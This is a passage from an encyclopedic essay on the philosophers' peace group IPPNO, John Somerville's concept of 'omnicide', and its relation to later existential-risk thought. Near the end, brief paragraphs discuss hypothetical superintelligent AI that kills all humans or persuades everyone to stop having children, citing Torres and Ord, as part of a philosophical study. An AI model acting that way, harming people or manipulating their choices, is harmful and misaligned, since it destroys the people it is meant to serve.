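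The meetings were held every two years, as the constitution set out, and moved between three countries, but the work remained centred in North America. In 1988 philosophers who wanted to speak in Brighton still had to send their papers to IPPNO's secretariat in El Cajon, California, which had the same address as Somerville. Howard Friedman, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut who was then the North American section's executive secretary, called his section the "chief locomotive" of the whole organisation in *IPPNO News* (Friedman, 1991). He hoped that contact with the other sections would lead some of them to renew their activities.

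### What the members argued

George Hampsch, whose file in Somerville's papers includes the IPPNO newsletter for spring 1989, came closest to setting out the group's position in a book. In *Preventing Nuclear Genocide* (1988), a collection of four essays on the ethics of war and peace, he urged readers to consider the security of the whole world, not just that of their own country or bloc. He also asked what would allow nations with conflicting social systems to live in lasting peace. On this view, the two sides can make peace without first settling their argument about communism. Although Hampsch was a close colleague of Somerville, he used "genocide" rather than Somerville's word "omnicide" in his title.

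Paul Allen, who taught Somerville's play *The Crisis*, drafted a more practical proposal in November 1988, titled "Soviet-American Visits and Interaction". Siekierski lists only the title, but visits would have addressed a weakness of conferences, where people meet for only a few days and spend them reading papers to one another.

In June 1991 Ronald Santoni, of Denison University in Ohio, was IPPNO's delegate to a United Nations conference at Sochi, on the Soviet Black Sea coast, where he gave an address arguing on moral grounds for abolishing nuclear weapons. Concerned Philosophers for Peace's *Santoni Serves as Delegate at UN Conference* (1991) adds that he was the spokesman for a working group on peace and global security. Such a moral case need not depend on showing that deterrence will fail, because if it is wrong to threaten millions of civilians, it is wrong even if the threat keeps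 the peace. Somerville had relied much more on the consequences of using the weapons.

Thomas Daffern, a British philosopher and historian who became IPPNO's international coordinator, took the idea of dialogue furthest from its Cold War origins. He wrote his doctoral thesis on the search for peace from 1945 to 2001. According to his biography, Lulu's *Dr Thomas Clough Daffern*, he proposed a new kind of history, "Transpersonal History", as a way for rival spiritual and intellectual traditions to discuss peace rigorously. IPPNO had started with dialogue between two ideologies, and Daffern wanted to include religions as well. Labour International's *A European Peace Agency* describes his more recent plan for a body of professional peacebuilders, established by treaty and modelled on the European Space Agency, to prevent and mediate conflicts.

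### Whether the dialogue could be open

Soviet philosophers worked for the state, and for most of the period they could not publicly reject Marxism or oppose their government's foreign policy. Kursanov, one of the Soviet delegates in Mexico City, had even presented the Soviet people's single philosophy as an advantage. The exchange of ideas was also lopsided. Somerville's quarterly had published Soviet philosophy in English translation since 1962, but in the decade or so after 1968, only about 60 of some 2,700 items in two leading Soviet philosophy journals dealt with American philosophy.

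Critics doubted Somerville's independence too. The harshest was George L. Kline, an American specialist in Russian philosophy, who called him "uncritically pro-Soviet and abjectly Stalinist" in *Discussions with Bocheński concerning Soviet marxism–leninism, 1952–1986*. Kline was judging Somerville's 1946 book on Soviet philosophy, which he compared unfavourably with a 1950 study by the Polish philosopher J. M. Bocheński. His charge helps explain why someone who knew Somerville's book might have been wary of an East–West association headed by him, but it does not show that IPPNO was run on Soviet lines nearly forty years after the book appeared.

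Two episodes at the Brighton congress, both outside IPPNO's sessions, illustrate the difficulty. *Cutting the Mustard*, an editorial in the British journal *Philosophy*, describes both. Julius Tomin, a refugee philosopher from Czechoslovakia, told a session that the Soviet authorities would admit him to the next congress, in Moscow in 1993, only if he resumed his Czech citizenship or became British. The chairman ruled this irrelevant to the session's theme. Then, on the same day as IPPNO's second session, Karl Popper gave a lecture. His *The Open Society and Its Enemies* is a famous attack on Marx, among others. The Soviet delegation was responsible for translating the lecture into Russian, but most of the delegates had decided to go sightseeing and had given their interpreters the afternoon off. Chinese and Japanese philosophers who relied on the Russian version could not follow him. With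 evident irony, the editorial calls this a "funny coincidence".

How much this matters depends on what a dialogue is for. A dialogue meant to find out what is true fails when half the speakers cannot say what they think, even if both sides get equal time. Preventing a war may require less candor. A Soviet academician who repeats the official line at least tells the Americans what it is, and he may take what he hears back to people with influence. For this purpose, a loyal official such as Fedoseyev, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, could be more useful than a dissident.

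This defence has a weakness. Americans in IPPNO could freely attack their government's refusal to rule out the first use of nuclear weapons, and Soviet colleagues could safely agree. But in 1983 those colleagues could not have criticised the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe as freely. Even if the organisers divide the time carefully, a conference is one-sided when its speakers criticise only Washington.

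Somerville told the Los Angeles Times that he believed Soviet offers to disarm because they served Soviet interests. That was a reason to take the offers seriously, but it did not make Soviet philosophers free to object to a bad one.

Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness, glasnost, did more for the discussion than any rule about speaking time. In November 1989 the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow held a conference on the ethics of nonviolence, with about forty participants, thirteen of them from the West. Crowell (1990) reported in *Exploring The Ethics Of Nonviolence In Moscow* that the main organiser, Abdusalam Guseinov, openly rejected Marx's belief that violence was necessary. Participants from Latvia and Lithuania described their peoples' nonviolent efforts to free themselves from Soviet rule. This was not an IPPNO event, but IPPNO held its own conference in Moscow the following year,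 where Soviet speakers probably had similar freedom.

### The quarrel with Concerned Philosophers for Peace

By then IPPNO had fallen out with its main American partner. Concerned Philosophers for Peace (CPP) began in 1981 as PANDORA (Philosophers Against Nuclear Destruction of Rational Animals), a name it soon dropped as sexist and exclusionary. In 1984 its members voted by post to affiliate with IPPNO. Three years later IPPNO set up a separate US section. According to Gay, some CPP members had understood that CPP was IPPNO's only American affiliate, but Somerville maintained that it was not. They could not settle the matter, and CPP formally broke away.

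The question may have mattered because, under IPPNO's constitution, the presidents of the national sections elected the international president. Whoever led the US section would cast the American vote, and CPP might have had none. Gay does not give this reason. He is the only witness to have published an account of the quarrel, and he was on one side of it, having taken over CPP's newsletter in the year of the break. Somerville's papers include minutes and writings on the two groups from 1985 to 1989, which may differ from Gay's account.

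CPP went on talking to the Soviets, so the quarrel does not seem to have been about whether to do so. It planned a book with the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, and the book came out in 1994. According to Kunkel's *Report from Knoxville* (1991), two to four reviewers read each American submission without knowing who had written it, and an editorial board made the final choice. Tatjana Alekseeva, the Moscow editor, collected the Soviet essays.

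Gay writes that relations stayed cordial after the break, but Friedman's account suggests they needed some repair. He attended CPP's conference in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 1991 "specifically to begin rebuilding bridges", called the earlier difficulties regrettable, and promised that IPPNO would cooperate with CPP rather than compete. The two groups planned a joint session for a congress on violence in Montreal the next summer, with papers chosen on merit regardless of the author's group. The groups also shared members. Santoni, who had just become president of IPPNO's North American section, was president of CPP in 1996.

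### After Somerville

Somerville had been seriously ill for more than a year when he resigned as president of the North American section on 14 March 1991. He asked Allen, the secretary, to take over. In September Allen passed the presidency to Santoni and made Friedman executive secretary. Somerville died in January 1994.

Redefining IPPNO's mission was a harder problem for the new officers than the succession. Friedman wrote that the group had to do this because the threat of omnicide had diminished. He wanted it to concentrate on achieving peace and to take up any global issue that might threaten peace. This would have kept IPPNO going, but without the narrow focus that had distinguished it from other peace groups, since almost any serious problem, from water shortages to trade, might threaten peace somewhere. IPPNO also lost the other half of its purpose, bringing the two blocs together,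 when the Soviet Union dissolved within weeks of the Knoxville meeting.

IPPNO kept its initials for continuity and, according to Kunkel, added the subtitle "Philosophers for Global Concerns". Friedman announced a session in New York on war and its victims, with papers on children and on estimates of nuclear casualties, and a series of "European Conversations on Peace" in London and continental Europe. He also wanted to start a refereed electronic journal, an unusual idea in 1991, and a network of members who would place one another's articles in local newspapers.

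The next international conference was to accompany the 1993 World Congress in Moscow. That congress took place, and its programme, preserved in the World Congress of Philosophy documents, included a symposium on the philosophy of nonviolence and time for philosophical societies to meet. The programme overview does not mention IPPNO by name.

The group later became International Philosophers for Peace but kept the initials IPPNO. WWPO's *Glen T. Martin*, an undated biography, names Martin, a philosopher at Radford University in Virginia, as the group's president. He also led an association campaigning for a world constitution and parliament. The biography describes him as chair of Radford's peace studies programme. He founded the programme in 1992 and chaired it for nearly thirty years, according to the Baltimore Post-Examiner's *Glen T. Martin and the Development of Peace Studies and Global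 Education*, so the biography was probably written before about 2022. It is unclear whether the group still meets.

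## Omnicide and later thought about human extinction

While IPPNO was looking for a new purpose after the Cold War, other writers began to study human extinction from any cause, including war, disease, asteroids and machines. In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave them a common term, "existential risk". *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of this research by two philosophers who have worked in it, dates the unified field from that paper.

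### Omnicide and existential risk

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A nuclear war that killed everyone, Somerville's central example of omnicide, would meet the first half of this definition.

An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe but not an omnicide. Somerville had little reason to look for a word that covered asteroids as well as wars, because when he took up "omnicide", nuclear war was the obvious way for humanity to end soon. In the 1970s most scientists still doubted that sudden global catastrophes had ever happened, and suspected that the mass extinctions in the fossil record were only gaps in the evidence. Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed in 1980 that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, but according to Beard and Torres, the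 scientific community wasn't convinced until a huge crater in Mexico was rediscovered in 1990.

The two ideas also differ on outcomes that leave people alive. The rise of a world government that nobody could overthrow would not be omnicide, since it need not kill anyone, but it would be an existential catastrophe if it permanently prevented humanity from reaching its potential. Bostrom called such outcomes, in which human life continues but can never develop much further, "crunches".

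Somerville wanted the United States to disarm even if the Soviet Union did not, and he could regard Soviet domination as something people would at least survive. Anyone who feared that such domination would spread everywhere and never end would have to weigh it alongside extinction. Showing that disarmament made extinction less likely would then not be enough to justify it. The judgment would depend on whether the tyranny would really be permanent, and the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 is a reason not to assume that.

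The word "potential" also implies a view about what the future should contain. Bostrom was a transhumanist, someone who wants people to use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. If the world had abolished nuclear weapons and then lived in peace forever with the technology of 1986, he would have counted that as a failure, even though Somerville's campaign would have succeeded.

"Omnicide" sounds like the name of a crime, whereas an existential risk is a probability. Bostrom advised maximising the chance of avoiding existential disaster. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) cites an estimate by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unaligned" AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten. Even rough estimates like this help people compare dangers and decide which to work on first,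 which the name of a crime cannot do. But they can also hide the fact that somebody is creating the danger. An asteroid and an arms race might be equally likely to kill everyone, even though the people in the arms race could stop.

### Why extinction might be worse than mass death

Somerville's recorded case against nuclear war was about the people it would kill. Schell argued that extinction would also cancel all future generations, a second loss that was in a sense even larger. He separated the two losses by imagining two catastrophes. In the first, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive and may one day repopulate the earth. In the second, a substance in the environment makes everybody sterile and does no other harm. "Not one life would have been shortened by a single day," he wrote, but the species would die out. If the second catastrophe is terrible, it must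 be for some reason other than killing people.

The example does not fully isolate the loss of future generations, because sterilizing people against their will also wrongs them, and the last of them would grow old with nobody to look after them. A cleaner test is a world in which everyone freely decides not to have children. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Jan Narveson, writing in 1967, thought there would be nothing bad about it.

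Schell also made an argument that does not rely on the interests of people who will never exist. He took from the philosopher Hannah Arendt the idea of a "common world", made up of the institutions, art and knowledge that each generation inherits and passes on. People who write books or found cities expect this world to outlast them. The threat of extinction therefore damages something that living people already care about.

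Derek Parfit, another Oxford philosopher, compared three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he guessed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

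Counting deaths gives the opposite answer. If five billion people are alive, the first war kills 4.95 billion and the second kills only 50 million more. But those 50 million could have rebuilt and had descendants. The astronomer Carl Sagan was probably the first to calculate how many. Assuming that humanity would last another ten million years, with a constant population and lifetimes of a hundred years, he arrived at 500 trillion, or 100,000 for every person then alive.

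These figures greatly affect which actions are worth taking. If a treaty lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, it saves 50,000 lives on average when only the five billion living people are counted, and as many as five billion when every future life is counted equally.

Torres calls positions like Schell's and Parfit's "further-loss views". On these views, both the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct can be bad. On an "equivalence view", extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is, so an extinction that involved no suffering and cut no lives short would not be bad. People who hold either view can agree about every catastrophe that leaves survivors, and both think things get worse as the death toll rises towards 100 per cent. At 100 per cent, the badness levels off on an equivalence view but jumps on a further-loss view.

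The disagreement is largely about whether something can be a loss when nobody is left to suffer it. Equivalence theorists may say it cannot. Many utilitarians reply that a universe with more happy lives is better, even if nobody would miss those lives. This reply assumes that the future would be worth having. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Parfit later examined whether the good in all of history would outweigh the suffering.

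An equivalence theorist can still think extinction by catastrophe would be the worst thing that could happen, since it would have the largest possible number of victims. Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, adds that it might also cause a kind of despair that other disasters do not, because people could no longer console one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world.

Somerville is hard to place in either camp. In the Los Angeles Times interview he talks about the killing of every man, woman and child, but does not mention unborn generations. When he asks whether anyone could survive a nuclear war, he adds, "And my God, who would want to?" Someone who held Parfit's view would have a strong reason to want at least a few people to survive. But Somerville also insisted that omnicide differs from war in kind, whereas on the equivalence view, as Torres describes it, extinction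 differs from other catastrophes only in degree.

Neither clue is strong, and the interview doesn't settle the matter. The remark about survival was an exclamation, and the difference in kind concerned whether "war" was the right word, not how bad the outcome would be. Somerville was contrasting a conflict that most people survive with one that nobody survives, so the question of the last 1 per cent did not come up. Krieger, who took the word from Somerville, did include further losses, saying that omnicide would leave no memory of the past and no possibility of a future.

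### Extinction as a crime

Schell asked what crime it would be to cancel the unborn. He also asked, "In what court is such a crime to be judged?" Omnicide raises the same difficulty, because no one would be left to judge it.

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed a way round this in *Endangering Humanity* (2017). She argued for a new international crime of "postericide", defined as intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about human extinction or near-extinction. The conduct would not have to cause extinction, so a court could act while there were still people to protect. A leader who ran a country's nuclear forces recklessly could be guilty without ever firing a missile.

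Postericide has culprits, as omnicide does, and involves probabilities, as existential risk does. It also suits nuclear weapons because it covers recklessness, and hardly any leader intends to kill everyone. But a court would have to decide which risks were reckless, and that would revive the dispute about deterrence. A president accused of endangering humanity by keeping nuclear weapons would answer that they made war less likely, and the judges would have no agreed figures for testing that claim.

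An extinction caused by AI makes it even harder to identify a culprit. Torres considers how different moral views would judge a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) that killed everyone, though Torres is sceptical that this will happen. In the article, Torres uses "omnicide" to mean the "murder of everyone", so the machine itself could be the murderer. If omnicide requires human action, an extinction caused by AI qualifies only if building the machine counts as killing its victims. Most people would probably say that it does if the builders knew the danger, but would hesitate if they did not.

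Some philosophers use "human" to include any descendants of ours with at least a comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. If the superintelligence qualified, it could kill all eight billion people without causing human extinction in this sense. Torres writes that this would be more like genocide than omnicide. That seems a good reason to keep "omnicide" for the killing of all members of our own species, since every human being would have been a victim, whatever replaced them.

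Torres also imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children, using good arguments and no coercion. The species would die out over about 120 years. This would not be omnicide. An equivalence theorist would presumably have no objection, but a further-loss theorist would still see an enormous tragedy.

### Later uses of the word

The psychologist Lisl Marburg Goodman and the nurse and anthropologist Lee Ann Hoff published a book called *Omnicide* in 1990, during Somerville's lifetime. They drew on surveys in the United States and Europe and, according to the publisher's description, rejected the idea that innate aggression makes war inevitable. An abstract on suicideinfo.ca, apparently of a review of this book, gives their definition of omnicide as "world-wide numbness to the nuclear threat of annihilation". Somerville had complained of the same numbness, but he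 thought of it as an obstacle to preventing omnicide. If the abstract is accurate, Goodman and Hoff used the word for the state of mind that might allow the killing rather than for the killing itself.

Daniel Ellsberg kept much closer to Somerville's meaning. He had worked on American nuclear war plans before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) he describes the strategist Herman Kahn's 1960 idea of a device that would automatically kill everyone on earth. In an extract published by WTTW News, he notes that Somerville later called this outcome "omnicide". Kahn thought no country would build such a machine, but Ellsberg thought the superpowers had in effect done so, since the smoke from burning cities would starve the attacker as well as the victim. In The Nation's *The Secret Daniel Ellsberg Really Worries About*, he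 calls this system "omnicidal", although he expected it to kill almost everyone rather than everyone.

Ellsberg also addressed a question that Somerville had largely passed over, whether it is acceptable to threaten what it would be insane to do. In the Philosophy Talk radio discussion *The Doomsday Doctrine* (2019), he argued that a government uses its nuclear weapons whenever it threatens someone with them, as a robber uses a gun by pointing it. He conceded that the nuclear threat had kept Soviet troops out of West Berlin, but objected that it had also carried a real chance of killing nearly everyone in the northern hemisphere.

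Other writers have applied the word to the natural world. In 2009, Krieger linked it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. During the Australian bushfires of January 2020, the human rights scholar Danielle Celermajer wrote in Byline Times that "ecocide", the killing of ecosystems, was too weak a word for the destruction. "This is the killing of everything," she wrote. "Omnicide." The Sydney Review of Books credits her with having "reinvigorated the term".

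The New York Times' *How Does a Nation Adapt to Its Own Murder?* (2020) adopted her usage and said that the word invokes a crime people could not previously imagine because they had never witnessed it. But since at least the 1970s, people had been using the word for a crime nobody had witnessed. Taken literally, it did not fit the fires, which most Australians survived. But Celermajer used it for much the same purpose as Somerville. She compared her search for a name with Lemkin's search for "genocide", and identified people she held responsible. She may well have arrived at the word without knowing about Somerville.

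*Human Extinction* (Torres, 2024), a history of the idea from ancient Greece onwards, has a chapter called "The Invention of Omnicide". It comes between a chapter on entropy and one on the ways nature might kill us, so "invention" presumably refers to the means to kill everyone rather than to the word.

### Earlier is not the same as influential

Beard and Torres include Somerville and IPPNO in the prehistory of existential risk research, in one sentence of a passage mainly about scientists who warned of catastrophe. They quote the group's aim of preventing "nuclear and other threats to global existence", which makes IPPNO sound like an early institute for the study of existential risk. But that wording may date from after 1983, the year they give for the group's founding. The group's original name mentioned only nuclear omnicide, and its officers set out to widen its mission in 1991.

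IPPNO also had a predecessor. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, which began bringing together scientists from both blocs in 1957, 26 years before the Montreal meeting.

Among philosophers, the German thinker Günther Anders had a much stronger claim to be a forerunner. By the early 1960s he was arguing that people can't imagine or feel the enormity of what their technology lets them do. He also thought extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who had ever lived, because nobody would be left to remember them. Torres quotes a description of him as "our most salient theorist of omnicide", though the word is now more often credited to Somerville.

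Schell called the middle part of his book "The Second Death", by which he meant the death of mankind. The resemblance to Anders is not enough to show that Schell borrowed from him, since the phrase also appears in the Book of Revelation. Similarly, Somerville wrote about the killing of everyone before Bostrom did, but that does not show that Bostrom or anyone else learned from him.

Influence usually leaves some record, as it did for Parfit and Schell, but nothing comparable connects Somerville to the founders of existential risk research. Ord studied under Parfit and calls him his "mentor". Sagan (1983) named Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* as one of the popular works on extinction that critics had labelled disreputable, so Schell was at least reaching people in the debate.

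Somerville's absence from some lists means little. Mogensen cites Gregory Kavka, Richard Sikora, Parfit, Bostrom and Ord for the argument that extinction matters because of all the good lives it would prevent, but Somerville is not known to have made that argument. His absence from the references in Torres's 2025 article is more telling. The article discusses omnicide by name, and its 83 references include works by Anders, Schell and Partridge but none by Somerville. Torres almost certainly knew of him, having co-written the history that mentions him only a year before.

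No citation of Somerville or IPPNO has been found in the work of Parfit, Bostrom, Ord or John Leslie, a Canadian philosopher who published a book on human extinction in 1996, though there may be one. If one of them did use the word "omnicide", he could have found it in a dictionary or in Ellsberg without knowing Somerville's argument.
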